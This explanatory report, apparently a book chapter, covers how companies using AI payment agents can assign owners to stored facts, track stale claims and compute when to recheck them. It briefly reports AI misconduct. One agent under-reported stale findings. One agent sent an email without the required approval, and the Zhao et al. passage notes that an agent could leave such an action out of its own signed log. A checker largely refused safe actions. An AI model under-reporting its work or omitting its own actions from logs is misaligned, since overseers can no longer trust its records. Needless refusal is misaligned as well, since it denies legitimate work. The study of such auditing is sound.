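For the smaller model, the tied claims performed best in all seven projects, and prose notes showed no detectable advantage over having no notes. A note that somebody checked a function doesn't help much unless it records what they checked it against. The larger model usually managed without help by reconstructing the old reference values from the code it was maintaining, which still contained them. The differences between its scores were not statistically significant. Newer models could presumably reconstruct the values too, but only if a copy of the old evidence survives, and in accounts payable that evidence may be a telephone call that nobody recorded.

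The experiment also suggests that claims should be divided finely. Only 14 to 18 of the 96 functions in each project were affected, but treating every function that used a changed file as suspect would have flagged 81 to 91. Similarly, if a company marks a whole supplier file as stale whenever someone edits the fax number, staff will soon ignore the marks.

A correct list of stale claims doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one session, the software identified every affected function, but the agent found reasons to dismiss most of them and reported only 22%. In another, the agent correctly reported all 17 affected functions, then broke the code while trying to repair it. The tests didn't cover the "partial" and "unknown" grades, so the case for separate evidence grades is based on reasoning rather than a measured benefit.

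For payments, the fingerprint has a more basic limit because it detects only changes in stored content, and the closure of a bank account changes nothing in the company's files. The record therefore also needs a shelf life, which runs out whether or not anyone has noticed a change.

### Keeping the old entry

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their software as a truth maintenance system for the memories of AI agents. It gives each memory one of four states. A memory is *active* if it is current and *superseded* if newer evidence has replaced its value. A claim that a superseded memory supported is marked *needs verification*, and a decision that used such a claim is marked *historical only*. For example, if an agent learns that a hotel has sold out, its memory that the hotel had rooms becomes superseded, a claim based on that memory needs verification, and a decision that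 used the claim is kept only as history.

PACMI never deletes or rewrites the old text, so it can still answer questions about the past. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared it with five other methods on 100 cases, each with six memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions: one about the present, one that took an outdated fact for granted, and one about the past. PACMI answered all the questions about the past correctly, while a method that had a language model rewrite outdated memories in place answered only 42% of them correctly. An accounts department also needs old values. If the pump firm complains about a missing payment from June, someone must be able to find out which account the company was using in June.

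Over all 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best rival made 29. But most of that advantage seems to come from a separate step that checks the question for outdated assumptions before the model answers. On the 100 questions with such an assumption, PACMI made 3 errors with this step and 50 without it. Switching off the spread of staleness along the links raised total errors only from 3 to 11, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0574). Each case had just six memories and the model's input had room for five entries, so the input usually included both the new evidence and the affected memories even without this spread. The effect could well be larger in a company with thousands of records, but nobody has measured it there. The researchers also supplied the dependency links, so the tests don't show whether software could have found them.

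Two of PACMI's design choices would suit payments badly. First, it marks an entry as soon as a link from a changed memory reaches it, without checking whether another reason still supports the entry, which Doyle's program did check. The benchmark had no cases where this would cause a mistake, but in the StateGraph trials described earlier, the software wrongly discarded far more sound entries when it didn't search for other support. Second, PACMI lets the agent keep using memories that need verification, at a lower priority. That is reasonable for restaurant suggestions, but an agent can't make a payment at a lower priority. EA-Graph's rule of withholding the answer is safer.

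### Who wrote each entry, and what is missing

Anna Whitlock can correct the bank details only if the record is accurate and complete. If the payment agent, rather than Priya Nair, had written the entry "confirmed by telephone, 14 April", the only evidence for the call would be an entry written by the same software that was trying to make the payment.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. An auditor can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

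Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that tells people "a person approves every external email". Its policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before it is sent, on a server that records the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment. In March, the firm's agent sends a document to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under an employee's name. The server's log, which the agent can't write to, contains no approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim. The agent's entry proves only that its chat window logged a confirmation under somebody's account.

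A second problem is that a log can omit events even if every entry is authentic. The agent's log in the example is signed, and each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, which helps expose later tampering. The log passes verification, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway, through which all external email must pass, recorded four.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no amount of signing can close this gap. If the agent sends an unapproved email and never logs it, its log is identical to the one it would have left by sending only the approved emails, and the signatures are valid either way. An auditor who reads only that log therefore can't establish that every email had approval. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dai and colleagues (2026) planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software keeps about itself.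 A chain of fingerprints over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

The proof assumes that the second record is accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent. Zhao and colleagues have not tried the auditing method on a real organisation. Still, the method suggests two additions to the claim record. Each dated entry should name the person or program that wrote it, and an important check should also have a trace that the payment agent can't write, such as the telephone system's log of the April call.

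The list of dependent actions also needs testing, because a correction can't reach a use that isn't on the list. Hsu and colleagues describe the same problem in software, where a function may read a value that its claim isn't tied to, so a change in that value produces no warning. They propose building the list in two independent ways and comparing the results. For the pump firm, the second source could be the company's bank statements. Every payment to the account ending 4471 should match an action on the list. If the statements show a yearly payment for a software licence that nobody had listed, then without this check the agent would have kept sending that money to the old account. Bank statements won't reveal the copy of the number in a buyer's spreadsheet, though, and that copy will stay wrong until somebody uses it to make a payment or notices the error.

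## Choosing the claim owner and what the name obliges that person to do

The owner in the claim record for the pump firm's bank account is Anna Whitlock, the head of supplier accounts. The company could instead have chosen the payments manager, whose agent uses the account number, or the IT manager, who runs the database. If it had waited to choose until $40,000 had gone to a thief, its managers would probably have disagreed about who was responsible.

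The survey behind Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) suggests how widely they might disagree. It asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer when an AI system makes a consequential mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter chose the employee using the system, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure. Jeremy Korst, who helped lead the study, told Bloomberg that senior leaders he asked about this most often replied that they had never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese news report.

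Other surveys produced different splits. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, asked who is to blame when an AI system harms an organisation. Of the respondents, 28% chose the board or executives, 20% said they didn't know, and only 2% chose the vendor, according to Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*. When the research firm GWI asked UK business leaders a similar question, 22% chose the AI provider and 34% thought responsibility was shared, according to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. Such broad questions probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the sensible answer depends on what went wrong. None of the answers in these reports was the person who keeps the system's information correct, though two-thirds of GWI's leaders said they had unknowingly acted on out-of-date data or insights.

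### Four tests for an owner

A claim owner has to be able to find out whether the claim is true, correct it if it isn't, answer before the action is due, and stop the system from using the claim while it is in doubt. The table compares the candidate owners for the pump firm's account number, including the data steward, who looks after a whole category of data.

| Candidate | Find out | Correct | Answer in time | Stop its use |
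|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originator (Tom Reyes, who typed in the number) | No, left in 2023 | No | No | No |
| Data steward (Anna Whitlock) | Yes, her staff can call the firm | Yes | Yes, in office hours | Only if the company lets her hold payments |
| Action owner (payments manager) | With difficulty, having no contacts there | No | Yes | Yes |
| System owner (IT manager) | No | Could edit the entry, but wouldn't know what to enter | Yes | Yes, by locking the entry |
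| Outside supplier (the pump firm) | Yes, better than anyone | No | Perhaps, after a day or two | No |

Nobody passes all four tests at the outset. The rights to correct an entry and to hold a payment are permissions the company can grant in an afternoon, but knowing whom to call at the pump firm and being available when the question comes up depend on a person's job. So it makes sense to choose the owner for knowledge and availability, then grant any missing permissions. Whitlock needs only the right to hold payments to the account.

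Whitlock is a better choice than the payments manager, even though the payments manager has the most to lose from a bad payment. Accountants separate the power to edit account numbers from the power to release payments, because someone with both could redirect a payment and then release it. A manager whom the company judges on paying promptly also has a reason to accept a doubtful number on the last day of the month. Whitlock could misuse her right to edit the file, so a second person should confirm any change she makes.

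The pump firm knows its own account best, so it is the natural source of evidence. It can't be the claim's owner, because it has no access to the company's records and a fraudster would pretend to be the pump firm.

Sometimes the originator is the right owner. US police databases, for instance, make the agency that entered a record answer for its accuracy. Of the four invoice claims, the price is the one whose originator should own it:

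| Claim | Owner | How the owner learns of a change | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account belongs to the supplier | Head of supplier accounts | Calls to the firm, reports from buyers | The right to hold payments |
| The goods arrived | Warehouse manager | Recounts the crates | A deputy for the night shift |
| The price was agreed | Buyer who negotiated it | Takes part in any renegotiation | A second signature on price rises |
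| The approver had authority | Finance officer who sets spending limits | Notice from the personnel department | An automatic notice whenever an approver changes jobs |

The approver's authority is the hardest claim to assign. The finance officer set the limit, but the personnel department was the first to know that the approver had moved to another job in March. Without that news, the finance officer can't find out that the claim is false. The company could notify the finance officer automatically, or it could split the claim in two. The personnel department would own "this person is the head of maintenance", and the finance officer would own "the head of maintenance may approve up to $50,000". When no single person can pass all four tests, the claim often combines two separate claims.

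### What the owner has to do

Once her name is in the record, Whitlock has to respond when the gate triggers a check, within the time limit the company has set for that kind of payment. She has to look into doubts, such as the 3 November rumour that the pump firm is changing banks, and write down what she finds. If the number is wrong, she corrects it and makes sure somebody follows the links to everything that relied on it. She can give the work to her staff, as she did when Priya Nair made the April call, but she decides whether the result is good enough.

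Whitlock doesn't guarantee that the number is correct, since the pump firm could close its account tonight without telling anyone. She would be at fault if she had ignored the rumour or skipped a check that was due, but not merely because the number turned out to be wrong.

### Named people, named roles and handover

The owner field is itself a claim that can go out of date. If the company had named Tom Reyes in 2020 and never updated the record, the gate would still be sending him questions even though he left in 2023. Naming only a team avoids that problem, but each member can then assume that a colleague is handling the question. In a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, a third of 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and UK did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*.

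It is better to record a role that only one person can hold at a time and have the software look up the current holder in the staff directory. People then see "Head of supplier accounts: Anna Whitlock", and the record shows a vacancy as soon as she leaves. The role also needs a deputy with the same permissions, including the power to hold a payment, and a rule about when the deputy takes over, such as after two hours without a reply. If neither can be reached, the payment should wait. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, likewise recommends denying an agent's action by default when its human supervisors are unreachable.

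When someone leaves without a handover, the page they updated every quarter is no longer maintained, as TechRadar's opinion piece describes. A company can avoid this with a few steps.

1. When the personnel department enters a leaving date or a new job, the software lists every claim that person owns.
2. The outgoing owner writes down any open doubts, unfinished checks and useful contacts, such as who at the pump firm answers the telephone.
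3. The successor accepts the claims in writing, or refuses those that they can't look after.
4. Until somebody accepts a claim, the outgoing owner's manager answers for it, and the gate holds large payments that depend on it.
5. The permissions move to the successor on the same day as the claims.

If the owner leaves suddenly, nobody will write the note in step 2, so owners should record doubts as they arise.

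A new owner doesn't need to check everything again. If Whitlock owns the records for 900 bank accounts and each call takes ten minutes, her successor would need 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to recheck them all. A change of owner doesn't make an account number less likely to be right, so earlier checks should keep their dates and shelf lives. The successor can begin with the accounts that have open doubts and those due to receive large payments.

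### Claims from a vendor or a model

Suppose the company pays an outside service to confirm that bank accounts belong to the firms named on them. The service becomes the source of the claim, but Whitlock should still own it. If the service is wrong, its contract may entitle the company to some compensation, but the company will already have paid a thief. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) makes a similar point about AI vendors, whose promise to reimburse a business that gets sued doesn't prevent the lawsuit and is almost certainly capped.

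Whitlock's work changes when the claim comes from an outside service. She can't inspect the service's records, so she needs to know how often it updates them, and she should have her staff phone a sample of suppliers to test its answers. The contract should name a person to contact about errors and set a deadline for correcting them. She should also keep a copy of each answer with the time it arrived, because a company that logs only its own payments would have no record of the service's answers. Observer describes the same gap in a future chain of medical agents, where each party's log records what that party did but no log records what passed from one to the next.

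If the service doesn't show how old its information is, Whitlock could rely on it only for small payments. IMDA similarly advises looking for an alternative to outside agents that lack adequate security and logging features, or narrowing their use.

A model can't own a claim, even one it originated. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller, Jake Moffatt, that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts. Model suppliers also shift responsibility to their customers. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one large provider's updated terms make the business customer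 "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake.

A workable rule is that a model's claim belongs to whoever would own it if a clerk had entered it. If the agent reads the pump price from a scanned contract, the buyer owns that price. If the agent concludes from the ledger that nobody has paid the invoice, the accountant who keeps the ledger is the natural owner, because the conclusion is only as reliable as the ledger. If nobody will own a model's claim, the company shouldn't store it as a fact.

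Some evidence suggests that treating software as a member of staff makes people check its work less closely. A team led by Emma Wiles of Boston University asked 1,261 managers to review documents with planted errors, telling them that the work came from an unnamed AI tool, a human colleague called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. The differences across the whole sample were small. But SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports that managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee monitored the AI team member's work 16% less intensively than the unnamed tool's. That result comes from one subgroup of the 813 responses that the researchers considered reliable, so it needs repeating, but it is still a reason not to enter "payment agent" in the owner field.

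### Two regimes that attach names to duties

The UK created its Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for committee decisions. The regime has covered banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out what that person answers for. Banks and the largest other firms must also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, so they can find gaps before anything goes wrong. A similar map might help other companies with AI. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that only 34% of senior executives in a Pearl Meyer survey said it was consistently clear which executive or team makes decisions about AI.

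A regulator can act against a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Firms must also take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information needed for the job, and must have a handover policy. The original rules let somebody cover a temporary or unexpected absence for up to twelve weeks without the regulator's approval.

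Relying on a vendor's claim raises a problem similar to one at TSB, a British bank. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier running the platform. In the regulator's view, he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Although the supplier itself had said it was ready, the regulator held a named manager at the bank responsible for relying on that claim.

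When the regulator reviewed the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator so. The regime also works at the level of whole departments, so a statement of responsibilities wouldn't mention the pump firm's account number.

Section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 comes closer to individual facts. It requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a statement with every quarterly and annual report, certifying that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They also accept responsibility for internal controls that bring them material information from the rest of the company.

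Two executives can't check thousands of figures themselves, so many companies have built chains of internal certification, in which each person signs for what they are in a position to know. The Act doesn't require these chains. A warehouse manager might certify the stock count, a divisional accountant would rely on that count when certifying the division's results, and the finance chief would rely on the accountant.

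The weakness is that people higher up can say they relied on those below. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. His lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden the company's fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. For payments, a quarterly signature would also come too late. But Whitlock could certify each quarter that her staff had made the required calls, which would give the payments manager some basis for trusting the dates in her records.

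### Duties under the EU AI Act and Singapore's guidance

Three articles of the EU's AI Act bear on ownership, all for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the log must show which database the system searched and who verified the result. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

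These people are closer to action owners than to claim owners. Article 26 also covers input data, but it requires only that data under the organisation's control be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A benefits agency could comply and still have nobody responsible for whether a particular claimant's recorded income is correct.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include policing and eligibility for public benefits. An amending regulation, published on 24 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed that date to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk AI embedded in products has until 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Paying suppliers isn't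 on the Annex III list, so the invoice agent would normally fall outside these duties even once they apply.

Singapore's guidance covers agents that make payments. The government launched it in January 2026, and IMDA published a revised version in May. It recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". That is too loose for claims, because a chain of supervising agents needs to end with a person. The guidance also suggests dividing duties among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, but it doesn't make any of them responsible for keeping stored facts correct.

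Two of its case studies show the difference this makes. PwC Singapore has a "use case owner" who is accountable for an application that drafts report sections, a technical team that maintains the software, and specialists who review the drafts. PwC also updates the application's templates when regulations change, but the case study doesn't identify a role responsible for this. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, comes closer to claim ownership because a named person has to restate the important figures before each monthly run of its payroll agent. The human resources director does this by issuing a digital credential that sets the government contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. This account comes from the company itself and includes no error rates.

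### Whether accountability improves the work

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological research on what happens when people know they will have to explain their judgements. They found that this accountability often fails to improve thinking and sometimes makes it worse. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their judgements towards it, and those who learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves tend to defend the decision.

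People were most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would be accountable to an audience whose views they didn't know. The audience also had to be well informed, entitled to ask, and interested in accuracy and in how people reached their answers. Whitlock should therefore know before she checks the account that an auditor may ask how she checked it. If the only person who ever asks is a payments manager who wants the money sent today, she will know which answer the manager prefers.

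In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants carried out a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have this benefit. If a company holds Whitlock accountable for how quickly she answers, she may answer quickly without checking any more carefully.

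The evidence is less settled on whether to judge people on their methods or their results. Earlier research mostly favoured methods. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. But accountability for methods was better at getting forecasters to share useful knowledge.

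But a claim owner may have hardly any results to learn from, while those forecasters had many. If one bank account record in a thousand becomes false each year, someone who owns 300 records has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) that none will become false that year, however little checking they do. So a company should judge each owner mainly on whether they made the calls and followed up doubts, and use error rates to compare whole departments or checking methods.

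Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) studied the software components of Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Don't Touch My Code!* Components with many minor contributors, each responsible for less than 5% of the changes, tended to have more failures, even after the researchers allowed for size and complexity. Components tended to have fewer failures when one developer had made a large share of the changes.

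Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014) found only a weak relationship in seven open-source projects, and a component's size mattered much more. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) found the relationship again in four Microsoft products. Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016) added code review to the measure of ownership and found that components were more likely to have defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them.

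All these studies measured who had worked on the code, and none tested the effect of recording an owner's name. Difficult components may also attract more contributors, so the difficulty could explain the failures. The results fit the idea that an owner should know the subject well, but they don't show that naming someone will make that person learn it.

### When the owner becomes a scapegoat

The most serious objection to naming owners is that the company will blame them for failures they couldn't prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, protecting the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system.

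Suppose the gate sends Whitlock 200 accounts to check on the last day of the month. At ten minutes each, they would take more than 33 hours. She confirms most of them without a call, one turns out to be false, and the claim record shows her name beside it. The company would have had to investigate how the error happened if there were no record, but now managers can stop at her name and never ask who decided how many checks one person should do in a day.

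Several people in the industry reply that ownership must come with real control. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware argues that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". On this view, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision they were actually able to make. Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make adds that an owner must have the authority to change or suspend the work. These opinions come from companies that sell software, but the EU's insistence on authority and support and the UK's test of reasonable steps rest on the same principle.

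For Whitlock, authority means that she can hold a payment without asking the payments manager's permission. Access means that she can see the contract, the bank's messages and the buyer's note about the rumour. She also needs time to make calls, which is harder for a company to provide than to promise. In the Boston University experiment, 98% of managers in the control group asked for an extra review when it was free, but only 45% did when it had a cost. If every call makes Whitlock's department miss its targets, she will make fewer calls, whatever her job description requires.

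A company can look for signs that its owners have too little time. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, and Hvizdalova suspects people of rubber-stamping when they approve 99% of what an AI system proposes. A high approval rate is ambiguous for stored facts, though, because a careful owner will confirm nearly all account numbers if 99.9% of them are correct. The time spent on each check is more informative, because an owner who confirms a supplier's account number in four seconds can't have telephoned the supplier.

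Owners also need a way to refuse a claim. Whitlock should be able to return one she can't look after, and the payments manager would then have to find another owner or pay the invoice by hand. If Whitlock has reported that her staff can make 60 calls a week and the company sends her 200, the manager who set that workload should answer for the missed calls.

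## Calculating when a claim must be checked again

Whitlock's staff can make 60 calls a week, and a call about a $30 invoice takes as long as one about the $40,000 invoice. To decide which payments justify a call, the company has to compare the cost of a check with the loss it could prevent. The comparison uses five quantities, given here with illustrative values for the pump firm's account number.

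| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the claim is false | 0.02 |
| θ (theta) | Loss from acting on the claim if it is false | Varies with the payment |
| κ (kappa) | Cost of holding the action | $200 in staff time and late fees |
| c | Cost of one check | $5 for a ten-minute call |
| r | Reliability, the chance that a check gives the right answer | 1 if perfect, 0.95 for a call |

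Whether the gate should pay, check or hold depends on which has the lowest expected cost, meaning the average cost over many similar payments.

### If the check is always right

A company that pays without checking loses θ in a fraction p of cases, so its expected cost is pθ. Holding the payment costs κ whether the number is right or wrong. With a perfect check, the company spends c every time and then holds only the payments with a false number, so the expected cost is c + pκ. Checking beats paying unchecked when

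pθ > c + pκ, or equivalently θ > κ + c/p.

The pump firm's threshold is $200 + $5/0.02 = $450, so it should pay a $400 invoice without a call but call before paying a $500 one.

Checking must also be better than holding every payment, which it is if c is less than (1 − p)κ, or $196. The company should spend no more than this on checking the number before any single payment, because no real check can do better than a perfect one.

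The loss θ can differ from the invoice amount. If the company's bank usually recovers a quarter of misdirected money, θ for the $40,000 invoice is $30,000.

### If the check can be wrong

The person who answers the telephone may misread a digit or be an impostor. Suppose a call gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether the number is correct or false, and that 20 out of 1,000 payments use a false number. The calls confirm 931 of the 980 correct numbers and wrongly reject the other 49. They catch 19 of the false numbers and wrongly confirm one. So the company makes 932 payments, one of which goes to a thief, and holds 68.

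Averaged over the 1,000 payments, that is $5 for the call, $13.60 for the holds and θ/1,000 for the missed fraud.

| Loss if the number is false | Pay unchecked | Call, and pay only if confirmed | Hold | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $8.00 | $19.00 | $200 | Pay |
| $1,000 | $20.00 | $19.60 | $200 | Call |
| $40,000 | $800.00 | $58.60 | $200 | Call |
| $200,000 | $4,000.00 | $218.60 | $200 | Hold |

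The company should pay amounts below about $979 without checking, and call before paying amounts from there up to about $181,400. Above that, it should hold the payment or find a better check. The lower threshold is more than twice the $450 it would be with a perfect check, mainly because false alarms delay good payments.

Wang and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds generally for a check that is equally reliable on true and false claims. As θ rises and everything else stays fixed, the best choice moves from proceeding to verifying, and then to declining without verifying. If the check costs too much, the middle range disappears. When it exists, its boundaries are

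θ₁ = (c + (1 − π)κ) / (pr) and θ₂ = (πκ − c) / (p(1 − r)),

where π = (1 − p)r + p(1 − r) is the chance that the check confirms the claim, which is 0.932 here.

There is an upper boundary because one in 932 confirmed numbers is still false. On a $200,000 payment, that is an expected loss of about $215, which is more than the cost of holding it. A perfect check would remove the upper boundary, provided c is less than (1 − p)κ. The boundary also depends heavily on κ. If holding a large payment would stop a delivery and cost $2,000, a call would be worth making for payments up to about $1.86 million.

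### Checks that cannot change the decision

Suppose the invoice is for $600 and a call raises an alarm. Of the 68 alarms in every 1,000 calls, 19 are genuine, so the chance that the number is false is 28%. The expected loss from paying is $168, still less than the $200 cost of holding. The company would pay regardless of the call's result, so it shouldn't call. The same is true of every payment below about $716. Above about $186,400, the company would hold the payment even if the call raised no alarm, so a single call wouldn't help there either. Both conclusions follow from Howard's principle about the value of information.

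A designer might instead score each check by how much it reduces the expected loss on the planned payment. Wang and colleagues show that this score can never justify a check. The call lowers the chance of a false number to about 0.1% in 93.2% of cases and raises it to 28% in the other 6.8%, so the average is still 2%. A company that intends to pay regardless spends $5 without changing its expected loss.

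Two checks can be worth making even if neither is worth making alone. For the $200,000 payment, one clean call isn't enough to justify paying. But if the company makes a second, independent call after a clean first one and pays only when both confirm the number, the expected cost falls to about $43, compared with $200 for holding. A gate that evaluates only one call at a time would hold the payment.

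AMV-Guard, the software that Wang and colleagues built, looks two checks ahead when no single check is worth its cost. On their development cases, a version that looked only one check ahead let 17.0% of safe actions go ahead, and looking two checks ahead raised this to 100%. Neither version let a harmful action go ahead. The average cost of checking rose from 0.059 to 1.213 units, so the first version had kept this cost low mostly by refusing to act.

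The gate should make this calculation, because an agent left to choose its own checks may choose badly. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave language models six stored facts about a business decision and let them look up the sources of two. One fact stated a restriction on the most tempting option, but a newer record had withdrawn that restriction. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, looked up that fact in only about a fifth of trials and followed the outdated restriction in about three-quarters. When Nakayashiki redirected one of the two checks to the restriction, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

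The redirection relied on knowing which fact was decisive, which a real gate would have to get from the company's list of material claims. Showing the models the date of the newest record for each fact made little difference. In a later version of the test, a one-sentence instruction to prefer facts that limit an option worked about as well as the redirection.

### How long a check lasts

The chance that an account number is false grows with time since the last check. If changes arrive at a steady rate λ and are permanent, then after time t the chance is

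p(t) = 1 − exp(−λt).

At λ = 0.05 a year, about one supplier in twenty changes its account each year. A perfect check becomes worthwhile again when p(t) reaches c/(θ − κ), so its shelf life is

t = −ln(1 − c/(θ − κ)) / λ.

| Loss if the number is false | Chance at which a new check pays | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|
| $450 | 2% | 147 days |
| $1,000 | 0.63% | 46 days |
| $10,000 | 0.05% | 4 days |
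| $40,000 | 0.013% | 22 hours |

For the $40,000 invoice, the company should in effect check the number every time. Under these assumptions, the placeholder shelf lives in the pump firm's claim record are too long, since a year works only for amounts up to about $300 and 30 days only for amounts up to about $1,400.

A company should often wait longer before repeating a less reliable check, because false alarms make the check more expensive. At 95% reliability, they add about $10 to the $5 cost of a call about a correct number. For a $1,000 payment, the company should then wait about 136 days after a call that finds no problem before calling again, assuming the number had a 2% chance of being false before the first call.

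The formula counts the benefit of a check for only one payment. If the agent will use the same number several times in the next few days, the call is worth making sooner. The formula also assumes a constant rate of change, although a merger or a bank closure can move many accounts in the same month.

### Facts that change back, and a limited number of checks

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, allow a fact to return to its old value. Suppose the pump firm sometimes has customers pay a lender's account for a while and then goes back to its own. If it leaves its usual account at rate λ and returns at rate μ, the chance that the recorded number is wrong is

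p(t) = (λ / (λ + μ)) × (1 − exp(−(λ + μ)t)).

The one-way formula is the special case where μ is zero. With λ = 0.05 and μ = 5 a year (a typical absence of about ten weeks), the chance levels off near 1%. The shelf life for a $1,000 loss rises from 46 days to 72. For a $600 loss, a new check pays only once the chance reaches 1.25%, so age alone would never justify one.

Their measure of a check's value is zero when a fact is certainly true or certainly false and peaks in between. In the invoice example, it equals the smaller of p(θ − κ) and (1 − p)κ, which is what a perfect check would save before subtracting its cost. They then multiply this value by how often the agent uses the fact and how long the answer stays useful.

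They also set a minimum value per unit of effort, which rises when checks are scarce. If Whitlock's staff are already making all the calls they can, the cost of another call is the benefit of the one it displaces. If that benefit is $50, c should be $50, and the threshold for a perfect check rises from $450 to $2,700.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen3-8B, working through 2,000 steps in a simulated world. The agent started with 26 correct notes about things like open paths and price ranges. The world then changed without warning. Every check used a step that the agent could have spent on its task, and the main comparison allowed at most 12 checks per 100 steps.

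| Method | Success on steps where checking could matter |
|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% |
| Random checks | 60.8% |
| Checks on a fixed schedule | 61.4% |
| Checking doubts immediately, without weighing their value | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% |

With no limit on checks, ERRAND used 11.0% of its steps for checking, while immediate checking used 70.7% and still finished 4.5 percentage points behind the capped version of ERRAND. In a second simulated world, a schedule based on published rates of change succeeded on 68.3% of steps when those rates were roughly right, but on 46.7% when they were not. ERRAND succeeded on 66.5% to 69.7% of steps across a tenfold range of rates.

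These results support choosing checks by value when checks are scarce, but the simulation differs from accounts payable in ways that probably favour the method. Its facts changed far more often than bank accounts do. The agent also got evidence without a separate check whenever a task happened to test one of its notes, while a company may learn that it has paid the wrong account from a supplier's complaint, after the money has gone.

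### One account number behind twenty payments

Suppose the agent makes twenty payments of $500 to the pump firm before anyone would notice if the money was going to the wrong account. Each payment is below the $979 threshold, so a gate that applies the threshold to each one separately would never require a call. But all twenty use the same account number, so together they are one $10,000 exposure. Paying them all unchecked has an expected cost of $200, compared with about $29 for calling once and paying only if the firm confirms the number.

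The gate should therefore add up everything that will depend on a claim before someone would probably discover an error in it. This also catches a fraudster who splits a large invoice.

The comparison assumes that a hold costs $200 in total, for instance because the main cost is one investigation of the account. If each delayed payment costs a separate $200, holding all twenty costs $4,000, and a 95% reliable call is no longer worth making, although a perfect check still would be.

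Some actions depend on several claims. If the invoice depends on four, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 7.8%.

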